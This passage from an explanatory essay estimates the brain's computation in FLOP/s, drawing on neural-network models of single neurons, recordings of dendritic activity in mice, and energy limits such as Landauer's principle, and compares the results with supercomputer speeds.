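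The claim that a neuron is "worth" seven layers also depends on what AUC counts as a good fit. The 2020 study treated 0.9911 as good, and the three-layer networks of 2026 beat that score on all 24 neurons, including every human one. By that standard, three layers would be enough for a human neuron. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the newer neuron models have no active ion channels in the dendrites apart from those at the synapses, and the inputs differ.

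### From one cell to a whole brain

Neither study estimates FLOP/s for the brain, but the architecture of the seven-layer network is public. Carlsmith counted the network's operations from its code and reports that Beniaguev thought the figure looked about right.

Each unit reads 35 milliseconds of activity from everything in the layer below. Because the network applies the same weights at every millisecond and can reuse the results it already has, each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per millisecond:

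- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units ≈ 3.4 million
- Total: 9.2 million multiplications and as many additions, or 18.3 million FLOPs per millisecond
- Per second: 18.3 million × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 FLOPs

That is for one neuron. Scaling up gives:

- All 86 billion neurons: 1.8 × 10^10 × 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s
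- The 16.3 billion cortical neurons only: 1.8 × 10^10 × 1.63 × 10^10 ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons up to 100 billion, so his total is 2 × 10^21. The whole-brain figure is about 700 times LineShine's Linpack speed, and the cortical figure is about 140 times that speed. Colossus 2's theoretical peak of 2.9 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second is still almost twice the whole-brain figure.

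The result also gives a value for c of about 1.1 million FLOPs per synaptic event (1.8 × 10^10 FLOPs a second ÷ 16,000 incoming spikes a second). If every neuron in the brain received spikes at that rate, R would be 1.4 × 10^15, just above the top of its range, and the break-even value of c for LineShine would be about 1,600. The network's value is about 700 times that, so on this evidence the brain performs far more operations per second than LineShine.

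The cortical figure is the more reliable of the two, because most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with a few short dendrites, unlike layer 5 pyramidal neurons. Even in the cortex, layer 5 cells are among the largest. But the index suggests that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones, so a network that fits a human cell equally well might have to be bigger, though nobody has measured by how much.

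Carlsmith calls the study an interesting piece of evidence for a very high total but gives it limited weight. The total it suggests is 2 × 10^21, and Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require even 10^21. Carlsmith was also cautious because the work was new and unpublished, because the study required the network to predict both voltage and spikes very precisely, and because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. A journal published the study a year later, and a smaller network has since been found.

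### Depth and the number of operations

The number of layers is the most prominent result of these studies, but it is a poor guide to the number of operations. The one-layer network in the table above took 43 milliseconds of input, so it needed 1,278 × 43 × 128, or about 7.0 million, multiplications per millisecond. That is 77% of what the seven-layer network needs, although the six extra layers cut the ranking errors by more than half.

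The three-layer networks of 2026 require more computation than the seven-layer one. According to the *FCI neuron TCNs* page, each takes up 59 megabytes with four bytes per weight, so it has about 15 million weights. At one multiplication and one addition per weight every millisecond, each network requires 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, over one and a half times as many as the seven-layer network.

Counting units doesn't give the number of operations either. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900 artificial neurons per biological one, which is roughly the total in five to seven layers of 128. But 900 units with 1,000 inputs each would need about 900,000 multiplications per prediction, and the seven-layer network needs ten times that because each unit takes input from a stretch of time, not a single moment.

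A better program could also skip most of the network's work. The first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs by their weights for every millisecond, although at most about 16 of them carry a spike. Adding weights only where a spike has arrived would take about 70,000 additions per millisecond and save 5.7 million multiplications. This would reduce the network's total from 18.3 million FLOPs to about 7 million.

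### A much smaller model of the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound and wrote that further search would probably produce simpler models. They released their simulated inputs and outputs to help with that search.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network needed so many weights because its design didn't suit the problem. The network keeps no running record of past input, so it has to process the recent input again every millisecond, whereas a neuron retains gradually fading traces of past input in its voltage and chemistry.

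Their model has a small set of memory units whose values fade at different rates. Every millisecond, it adds up the inputs on each of 45 artificial branches, feeds the branch totals and the current memory into one hidden layer, and uses the result to update the memory. It makes its prediction from the memory. A version with 15 memory units and 5,329 adjustable parameters reached an AUC of 0.9915, slightly better than the convolutional network, which has nine or ten million parameters.

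The published sizes are enough for a rough count of its operations per millisecond:

- Synapses: 45 branches × 65 synapses × 4 FLOPs = 11,700. (The four are to weight the incoming spike, fade the old signal, add the two and add the result to the branch total.)
- Hidden layer: (45 branches + 15 memory units) × 30 hidden units × 2 FLOPs = 3,600
- From the hidden layer to memory: 30 × 15 × 2 FLOPs = 900
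- Updating the memory and reading out the prediction: about 300

That makes 16,500 FLOPs per millisecond, about 1,100 times fewer than the seven-layer network uses. The model can skip silent inputs too. Since all the synaptic signals fade at the same rate, the model can keep one fading total per branch and add to it when a spike arrives, which reduces the count to about 5,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

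Here are the totals that the different models imply, with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the same data:

| Model | AUC | Whole brain, all inputs (FLOP/s) | Whole brain, silent inputs skipped (FLOP/s) | Cortex only, silent inputs skipped (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 0.9911 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Leaky memory model | 0.9915 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^16 |
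| Integrate-and-fire | 0.9117 | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 |

LineShine's Linpack speed, 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is below every figure in the first row and above every figure in the second. The brain therefore performs more operations per second than the fastest supercomputer under one model but fewer under the other, even though both models predict the same neuron equally well.

The smaller model still needs 5 to 16.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is 4 to 14 times as many operations as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and more than Carlsmith allows for firing decisions. The integrate-and-fire neuron predicted spikes much less accurately, ranking an average of 88 silent milliseconds per second above a spike. When Spieler and colleagues removed their model's hidden layer, its predictions also became significantly worse. These results support the view that the simplest models leave out something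 real about pyramidal cells, whose dendrites do more than add up their inputs.

The figure of 5,329 is not final either. Spieler and colleagues note that the size a model needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit. Their best models also rely on knowing which inputs sit next to each other on the real cell, and scrambling that order made the predictions worse.

### Why a tree needs fewer operations

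The success of the branch model fits an argument that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Much of what dendrites do seems to be adding up the inputs on one branch and then transforming the sum non-linearly, so that the output isn't proportional to the input. Because dendrites form a tree, each synapse feeds into only one branch.

Take a neuron with 1,000 synapses, and allow one FLOP per addition and ten per non-linear step. Without dendrites, the cell adds 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the synapses among ten branches:

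- Each branch: 100 additions + 10 = 110 FLOPs
- Ten branches: 1,100 FLOPs
- Cell body: 10 additions + 10 = 20 FLOPs
- Total: 1,120 FLOPs

The neuron with branches can do things that the one without them can't, with only 11% more operations. Even if it had as many non-linear steps as synapses, the total number of operations would rise only about elevenfold. By contrast, the first layer of the convolutional network connects all 1,278 inputs to all 128 units, which no dendritic tree does.

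Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument, which assumes that the machine updates everything at every step. If synapses require computation only when a spike arrives, 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz need about one FLOP per millisecond, while ten branches updated every millisecond need at least 100. Dendrites could then raise the total a hundredfold or more. Experts also disagreed about the argument, though several whom Carlsmith consulted thought a few extra compartments per neuron would be adequate. An older result is consistent with their view. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the output of a detailed model neuron with a two-layer network, which explained 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single layer. But they didn't test whether it could predict the timing of individual spikes.

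### What the imitation leaves open

All of these models imitate a simulated neuron, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine. She added that researchers can't yet record the full input and output of a real neuron, which might be more complex than the simulated one. The models could also overstate the complexity that the brain uses. The simulated cell received random spikes, and the network had to reproduce its response to all of them. A real cell in a working circuit may receive only a small part of that variety, and the circuit may not need millisecond precision. ELSC leaves to future work the question of which of the neuron's capabilities the brain uses. Recordings from living animals are more direct evidence on that question than any fitted network.

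In the same Quanta article, London said that the relationship between a network's depth and its complexity "is not obvious", so nobody can say how much a fifth layer adds to four. Needing 1,000 artificial neurons to model a biological neuron doesn't make it 1,000 times as complex. A single layer with exponentially more units might be enough, though it would probably take far more data and time to train. London also wasn't sure that five to eight layers would be the final number, but defended the result by saying that the team had tried many architectures and that most had failed. The team hadn't tried the leaky memory model.

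Segev has since made a stronger claim, calling a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in the Hebrew University's statement on the 2026 study, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*. The statement also says that such a cell has abilities equivalent to those of a deep network, such as telling cats from dogs. In the preprint's experiments, however, the simulated cells received random spikes and had no task to perform.

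Needing a deep network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do what a deep network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but which can't run a supercomputer's programs. Imitating one neuron for one second with the seven-layer network takes 1.8 × 10^10 FLOPs, while a 152-layer image classifier needs only about 10^10 to label a picture. If the operation count measured ability, one pyramidal cell should be able to label almost two pictures a second.

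Beniaguev and colleagues describe a limit on what a neuron could learn. In their account, learning can change only the weights where inputs enter the network, which correspond to the neuron's synapses. The later layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's biophysics. Learning in a neuron therefore could not adjust all nine million weights to suit a task, as an engineer can in an artificial network.

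They also propose a test that would settle much of this. The network can compute useful functions, such as recognising handwritten digits, so researchers could use it to work out how to set a neuron's synapses to compute the same functions. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do things the simple models can't. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could compute such functions.

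## What recordings from living neurons show about computation in dendrites

It is hard to test whether living neurons use all this complexity, because until recently researchers could seldom record activity in several branches and the cell body of one neuron at once in a living animal.

### Branches as a layer of units

Poirazi developed the two-layer network of 2003 with Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel to describe how a pyramidal neuron works. They simulated a cell from CA1, part of the hippocampus, a brain region that handles much of memory and navigation. In the network, each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches is a unit in the first layer. It adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, which shrinks weak totals and limits strong ones. The cell body, the second layer, adds the branches' results and applies a threshold.

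The position of a synapse therefore matters. Suppose each branch passes on only a tenth of its total input when that total is below 5, but all of it when the total is between 5 and 10. Six inputs of 1 then deliver 6 to the cell body if they are on the same branch, but only 0.6 if they are spread over six branches.

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) later found that two such arrangements operating in parallel described a CA1 cell better than one, so a single synapse can influence the cell's output in more than one way.

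The preceding results are about models, but in 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues published recordings from human neurons, in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) lists the study as one of the first two to record from the dendrites of human cortical neurons with patch-clamp electrodes, which seal onto the cell's membrane. Gidon's team recorded from the cell body and the apical dendrite, the long main branch that rises towards the brain's surface. They found dendritic spikes, carried by calcium, that were largest when the input barely reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger.

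A response of this kind could let a dendrite compute exclusive-or, a logical function that gives a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is active:

| Input X | Input Y | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that adds weighted inputs and applies one threshold can't do this. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t, and let the unit fire when its total is above t:

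- To stay silent with no input, t must be at least 0.
- To fire for X alone, a must be greater than t.
- To fire for Y alone, b must be greater than t.
- The total for both inputs, a + b, is then greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t. The unit fires when it should be silent.

The first artificial neural networks had this limitation, and researchers overcame it by adding a layer, according to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a review of dendritic signalling.

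Gidon's team showed exclusive-or in a computer model built on their recordings, not in living neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* explains that the model's apical dendrite responds to either input but not to both, while the cell body fires if at least one is active. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested for exclusive-or in simulations of three human neurons. It worked in at least 18 of 20 runs when the synapses fired at random times, because the two inputs together held the voltage too high for further spikes. It failed when all the synapses fired at the same instant, because the voltage fell back too quickly. The researchers say experiments on real neurons are still needed to show whether the full effect occurs.

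Exclusive-or is also a poor guide to the number of operations. A unit with two weights of 1 can compute it by firing when its total input is between 0.5 and 1.5, which takes a machine one more comparison than an ordinary threshold.

### Mice in a virtual environment

The strongest evidence that branches act separately in a living animal came in July 2026. *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from CA3, another part of the hippocampus, in mice navigating virtual environments. The recordings used voltage imaging, in which a neuron makes a fluorescent protein whose brightness changes with the voltage across its membrane. The microscope corrected for the animal's movements and was fast enough to follow the voltage along the dendrites and at the cell body.

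The recorded neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. The mice searched for drops of water, and the researchers changed either the location of the water or the whole environment. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), from the university where Attila Losonczy led the work, describes three results:

- In a familiar environment, activity in the dendrites generally matched activity in the cell body.
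- When the reward moved, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern.
- In a new environment, some dendrites changed first, and the cell body adopted the new pattern only after the mouse had explored repeatedly.

*Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that branches near the cell body were tightly coupled to it and adapted faster than the far branches when the reward moved. In a new environment, the far branches changed first, and the nearer ones changed later, along with the cell body. While the mice rested, dendrites that had been active together during navigation stayed coordinated in sharp-wave ripples, which are brief synchronised bursts of activity in the hippocampus.

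Unpublished simulations by Eilif Muller's group at the University of Montreal, which Mesa also describes, may explain why far branches lead. In a simulated piece of rat cortex, synapses near the cell body strengthened only after dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes. Far synapses could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active at once.

Noguchi and colleagues conclude that the dendritic tree consists of "multiple independent computational units" whose coupling to the cell body depends on the task. But the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau, who wasn't involved, told Mesa that what looks like a computation inside one dendrite could come from the surrounding network, because neurons in CA3 send many signals to one another.

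Even a neuron that only adds could produce such a mismatch. Suppose one branch gets 4 millivolts of input at the old reward location and none at the new one, while another gets 10 at the new location and none at the old one. The cell body receives half of each branch's voltage and fires above 4 millivolts:

- Old location: 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the cell stays silent.
- New location: 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the cell fires.

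The first branch is active at the old location and the cell body fires at the new one, even though the neuron has only added its inputs. The mismatch alone therefore shows that branches can carry different signals, but not that each branch transforms its input in a complicated way.

### Coupling between branches and cell body

Other recordings show the whole dendritic tree acting largely together. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, used voltage imaging on pyramidal neurons in layer 2/3 of the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They recorded the cell body and several apical branches simultaneously in anaesthetised and quietly awake mice. They also gave the cells a channel that opens in blue light so they could excite a chosen part of a neuron.

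Researchers measured how closely the voltages in different dendritic branches rose and fell together below the threshold for a spike. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice, where 1 means that two signals move in perfect proportion. Because of measurement noise, even identical voltages would have given correlations of only about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively.

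In awake mice, brief local events in a single branch occurred only 3.25 times a minute, while spikes spread back from the cell body into the dendrites 77 times a minute. None of the local events set off a spike at the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that, in these conditions, the apical dendrites work as a largely unified electrical compartment.

That supports treating each neuron as one unit, but less strongly than the study's conclusion implies. Dividing 0.50 by 0.85 to allow for noise gives a correlation of about 0.59. Squaring this gives 0.35, so in awake mice the voltage in one branch accounts for only about a third of the variation in a distant one. The team also recorded only a few of each cell's branches at a time, so other local events may have occurred elsewhere in the tree.

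The branches may also behave alike mainly because they receive similar input. When the researchers shone light on one branch, the voltage usually changed mainly in that branch, so they infer that electricity spreading between branches accounts for less of the correlation. Branches that can act independently may not have received different enough input to do so while the mouse was sitting still.

The dendrites weren't passive either. In the far dendrites, the first spike in a burst was only about half as large as later ones, and spikes spread outwards best when the cell's firing was speeding up. The researchers suggest this helps control which synapses change during learning. A model of learning might need extra operations to include this effect, even if a model of firing could leave it out.

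Researchers have more often studied dendrites with calcium imaging, which detects the calcium that enters a cell when it is strongly active. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* reports that cell bodies and the far ends of their apical dendrites are strongly coupled in the mouse visual cortex. About 40% of events at the cell body faded as they spread along the dendrite, but neither running nor looking at images changed the coupling, which again suggests that each neuron works mainly as one unit.

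Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, studied the same type of cell as Noguchi's team, also in mice navigating virtual corridors. They recorded 34 active cells in 15 mice and found that the dendrites were generally active at the same time as the cell body. The sizes of their calcium signals matched well up to about 100 micrometres from the cell body and less well further out. A few events were much larger in the dendrite than in the cell body, which suggests that they began in the dendrite. Some of these fast dendritic events came just before the cell became more active for a while, though not at any particular location.

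An earlier calcium study of CA3 had similar results. In *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3*, Moore, Rashid and colleagues (2023) found that dendrites responded to location much as cell bodies did, although the basal dendrites, which grow from the base of the cell body, were less active.

### Signals that stay local

Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026), in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, looked at single synapses. They imaged the voltage in dendritic spines, where most excitatory synapses sit, and measured the voltage in the same neuron's cell body with an electrode. The neurons were in layer 2/3 of the touch-processing cortex, in anaesthetised mice. The average rises in voltage, in millivolts, were:

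| Condition | Spine | Nearby dendrite | Cell body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell body at rest | 23.3 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| After a puff of air on the whiskers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Cell body already receiving many inputs | 24.1 | 18.8 | 15.0 |

When the cell body was at rest, 80.1% of the spine events produced little or no detectable signal there. Cornejo and colleagues conclude that isolated inputs have very little effect on the cell body and that inputs arriving together are more effective.

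This fits the two-layer account, in which a branch passes on little until several of its inputs are active. It also fits simple addition to some extent, because 26 inputs of 0.58 millivolts each would add up to 15 millivolts. But the signal at the cell body was less than a quarter of the 2.66 millivolts the researchers calculated for a dendrite acting as a passive cable, which is harder to reconcile with the simplest model. The study gives some support to treating a neuron as several units, since it shows signals staying local. However, a signal that doesn't affect the cell body's firing doesn't contribute to the neuron's output, at least at that moment.

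Local events were more common in CA1. According to PIC Magazine's *Hungarian team advances neurophotonic*, the team behind the July 2026 results had described its imaging system in the journal Neuron. In that study, the team recorded voltage and calcium together at several points on CA1 dendrites. They found that isolated dendritic events were common and that coupling to the cell body weakened with distance. This favours treating a neuron as several units, but it isn't fully independent support because the same team used the same system for the CA3 work.

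It also offers a way to reconcile the voltage and calcium results. Voltage and calcium were less closely linked in dendrites more branch points away from the cell body, so a local voltage event there might produce too little calcium for calcium imaging to detect. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, a review of the method, adds that calcium imaging misses voltage changes below the firing threshold, including the drops through which inhibition may block other inputs.

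### Interfering with the dendrites

In most of these studies, researchers only observed the dendrites during behaviour. In *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used light to inhibit them. Their mice had to respond to sounds according to a rule that changed. In layer 5 of the auditory cortex, the apical dendrites mainly carried information about the current rule, while the cell bodies mainly carried information about the sound. Both carried information about the animal's choice. Inhibiting the apical dendrites weakened the cell bodies' signal for a rule-dependent choice.

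According to *科研人员发现单个神经元也能执行“智能计算”*, a report by 董 (2026) for the news agency Xinhua, study leader Xu Ninglong presented the work as evidence that a single neuron can carry out a key step of flexible thinking. The experiment shows that the cell body depends on the dendrites in this task. But inhibiting the dendrites would also block any information about the rule that arrives from other neurons, so the dendrites may combine the sound with a rule that other neurons worked out. The result favours at least two units per neuron, which is far fewer than one per branch.

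### One unit or several

The studies differ in the cells they recorded, the signal they measured and what the animals were doing:

| Study | Cells | Signal | Animals | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noguchi and colleagues | Hippocampus, CA3 | Voltage | Navigating | Several units |
| Balind and colleagues | Hippocampus, CA3 | Calcium | Navigating | Mostly one |
| CA1 study in Neuron | Hippocampus, CA1 | Voltage and calcium | Awake | Several |
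| Wong-Campos and colleagues | Cortex, layer 2/3 | Voltage | Anaesthetised or quietly awake | Mostly one |
| Cornejo and colleagues | Cortex, layer 2/3 | Voltage | Anaesthetised | Several, weakly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cortex, layer 5 | Two-photon imaging | Following a changing rule | At least two |

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Noguchi's team also found that activity in dendrites generally matched activity in the cell body in familiar places, and Balind's team also found that activity in distant branches was less closely tied to the cell body's. Dendrites and cell body differed most clearly when mice had to learn something or follow a changing rule. A pyramidal neuron probably acts much like one unit most of the time, but sometimes like several.

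All this evidence comes from mice. Human pyramidal neurons have larger dendrites and scored higher on the complexity index, so their branches may act separately more often. But nobody has recorded from them in this way during behaviour.

### What the recordings don't measure

Popular accounts made stronger claims. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* contrasts the new results with the traditional assumption that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is a single processor. In the same article, the neuroscientist Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz suggests "a neuron itself is already a neural network." Losonczy believes dendrites "dramatically expand" the capacity of each neuron.

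These studies measured voltage or calcium at points on the cell, not how many operations a neuron performs per second. To count operations, researchers would need to know when spikes arrived at thousands of synapses and how the cell responded, and then find the program that reproduces the response with the fewest operations. The correlation between two branches isn't enough to work this out, because two branches might be perfectly correlated while performing the same complicated calculation on the same input, and two others might differ only because they add up different inputs.

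Cornejo and colleagues detected an average of 1.49 events per second in each spine, which is the closest thing to a count. A neuron of this type has about 8,000 excitatory inputs, so if every one were this active, the cell would receive about 12,000 signals a second. This is a rough estimate of synaptic events in anaesthetised mice, and some of the detected events may have spread from elsewhere in the dendrite. It does not measure c, the number of operations each event is equivalent to.

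### A neuron with 50 branches

Dividing a neuron into branches doesn't change the number of synaptic events, so it adds only the work of processing each branch's total.

Take a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second. Adding each spike's weight to a running total takes 10,000 FLOPs per second. If the neuron is a single unit, an Izhikevich model of its cell body takes another 13 FLOPs per millisecond:

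10,000 + 13 × 1,000 = 23,000 FLOP/s

Now give it 50 independent branches, with 200 synapses each. Every millisecond, each branch needs one FLOP to let its old total fade, ten for a non-linear step and one to add the result to the cell body's total:

- Branches: 50 × 12 × 1,000 = 600,000 FLOP/s
- Everything else, as before: 23,000 FLOP/s
- Total: 623,000 FLOP/s

The branches make the neuron 27 times as expensive to model. The seven-layer network needs 18.3 billion FLOP/s for one neuron, about 29,000 times as much as the version with 50 branches. For all 86 billion neurons, the totals are:

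| How the neuron is modelled | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 23,000 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| 50 simple branches | 623,000 | 5.4 × 10^16 |
| 50 branches, each as costly as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 60 million | 5.2 × 10^18 |
| Seven-layer network | 18.3 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |

With 50 simple branches, each synaptic event counts as about 62 FLOPs. At this rate of events, the brain would need about 2,600 FLOPs per event to match LineShine's Linpack speed. LineShine's Linpack speed would therefore be about 41 times the brain's total, but its HPCG speed would be less than half that total.

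The third row uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure of 1,200 FLOPs per branch per millisecond, and its total is more than twice LineShine's Linpack speed. That total is probably too high, because it is based on 50 branches for every neuron, including the cerebellum's many tiny ones. Counting only the cortex's 16.3 billion neurons reduces the total to 9.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than half of LineShine's speed.

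Even if experiments established that every neuron has 50 independent branches, the answer would still depend on how much arithmetic each branch's activity is equivalent to. With 50 branches in each of its 86 billion neurons, the brain would match LineShine's Linpack performance if each branch did the equivalent of about 510 FLOPs per millisecond. If only cortical neurons were counted, each branch would have to do about 2,700 FLOPs per millisecond.

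## Limits set by the brain's energy and internal communication

Every estimate so far depends on how many arithmetic operations a neuron's activity is equivalent to, which nobody knows. The brain's energy supply provides a check that doesn't require this number. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, and physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps of computation. Dividing the 20 joules by that minimum gives the most such steps the brain could perform in a second.

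Twenty watts is a lot for an organ of this size. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), the brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants.

### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A bit that could be 0 or 1 before erasure is always 0 afterwards, so it has half as many possible states. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't decrease, so the number for the surroundings must at least double, which requires releasing heat into them.

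Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the ceiling for the brain is:

- Energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules
- Erasures per second: 20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22, also for 20 watts at body temperature, because it puts the energy per bit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The formula gives that value if the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) replaces the natural logarithm (0.693). This is probably a mistake, and it makes the ceiling 2.3 times too high.

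### From erasures to FLOPs

Erasing a bit is different from performing a FLOP. An AND gate, one of the basic logic circuits on a chip, erases information because its output doesn't always reveal its inputs. It outputs a 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise a 0, so a 0 could come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits of information and the output carries only about 0.8, so the gate erases about 1.2 bits.

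Arithmetic loses information in the same way. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result turns 16 bits into 8. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a FLOP on N-bit numbers loses about N bits in an ideal design and N × log N bits in a more realistic one, because the many gates inside the circuit each discard something. With base-2 logarithms, the ceilings are:

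| Assumption | Bits lost per FLOP | Ceiling for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per FLOP | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit numbers, ideal | 8 | 8 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit numbers, realistic | 24 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 64-bit numbers, ideal | 64 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 64-bit numbers, realistic | 384 | 2 × 10^19 |

Even the lowest of these is eight times LineShine's Linpack speed, so Landauer's limit can't show that LineShine performs more operations than a brain. The limit does constrain the highest estimates. The whole-brain total from the seven-layer network, 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is within the limit only if each FLOP loses no more than about four bits.

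### Does the ceiling hold?

Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive, but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the method's upper limit, because several experts were quite confident in arguments of this kind and other methods point to lower numbers. Some of the experts' arguments don't rest directly on Landauer's principle.

The main objection is that computation doesn't have to erase information. For example, a gate can output its first input unchanged, along with a second bit that indicates whether the two inputs differ. The two outputs determine both inputs, so the gate loses no information and Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. A computer built entirely from such reversible gates could in principle perform any number of operations on 20 watts. *Scenarios and branch points* lists DNA computing and other reversible molecular machines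 among the exceptions to the limit. Sandberg replies that correcting errors in such a machine would still take energy.

A neuron doesn't look reversible, because a huge number of input patterns lead to the same spike and the next cell can't recover which one occurred. The objection is stronger for the chemistry inside cells, where some reactions can run in both directions. But most of the evidence that the brain computes concerns spikes and synapses.

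Another gap in the argument is that Landauer's principle limits what the brain does, but a machine that simulates the brain may need far more operations, as in the pocket calculator example. The ceiling therefore applies to a machine only if its program is about as efficient as the brain's own methods.

### Why the brain should be far below the ceiling

Cells pay for their signals with ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them. Sandberg cites estimates by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that make it possible to compare these costs with Landauer's minimum:

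| Event | ATP molecules | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using one ATP molecule | 1 | 10^-19 | 34 |
| One synaptic transmission | 10^5 | 10^-14 | 3.4 million |
| One spike | 10^9 | 10^-10 | 34 billion |

Neural signals use far more energy than Landauer's minimum because they have to move enough ions to change the membrane's voltage, stand out from random thermal noise and arrive within milliseconds. That minimum applies to erasing information with no time limit.

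If the brain used all 20 watts for synaptic transmission, it could power 2 × 10^15 transmissions per second, only twice the top of the range for R. But it uses most of its power for other processes. In Lennie's energy budget, as Sandberg reports it, keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltage takes 38% of the energy, spikes take 13%, and transmitter release and related calcium movements take about 1%.

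How far the brain falls short of the limit depends on what counts as an operation, and Sandberg's paper contains two very different answers. One model of spiking networks loses roughly one bit per spike. At 10^11 spikes per second, erasing those bits would take at least 3 × 10^-10 watts, and the brain uses about 10^11 times that minimum. But Sandberg also supposes that each synapse does the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s. With 8,000 synapses on each of 100 billion neurons, the total is almost 10^21 FLOP/s. That puts the brain within a factor of 17 of the limit, or 7 if the limit is calculated with the natural logarithm.

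Ma and Guo put the brain even closer to the minimum power its computation requires. They multiply their total of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 128 bits per FLOP and find a minimum of 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, only 1.26 times as much. This ratio only restates their total, which depends on neurons being timed to a precision of 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Their figures would also require each ATP molecule to supply the energy for about 27 erasures, although a single spike uses a billion ATP molecules.

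### What the cortex spends on computing

*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the human cortex uses 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation, a ratio of 35 to 1. Communication includes sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter at the far end, while computation is the energy the receiving neuron uses to combine its inputs.

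The two figures add up to less than a fifth of the brain's 20 watts, because the 20 watts also cover the rest of the brain, upkeep, and the energy lost as heat when cells turn glucose into ATP. The ratio between the two figures depends on what counts as computation. If releasing transmitter at one synapse and not at another is part of the calculation, some of the 3.5 watts assigned to communication should be counted as computation.

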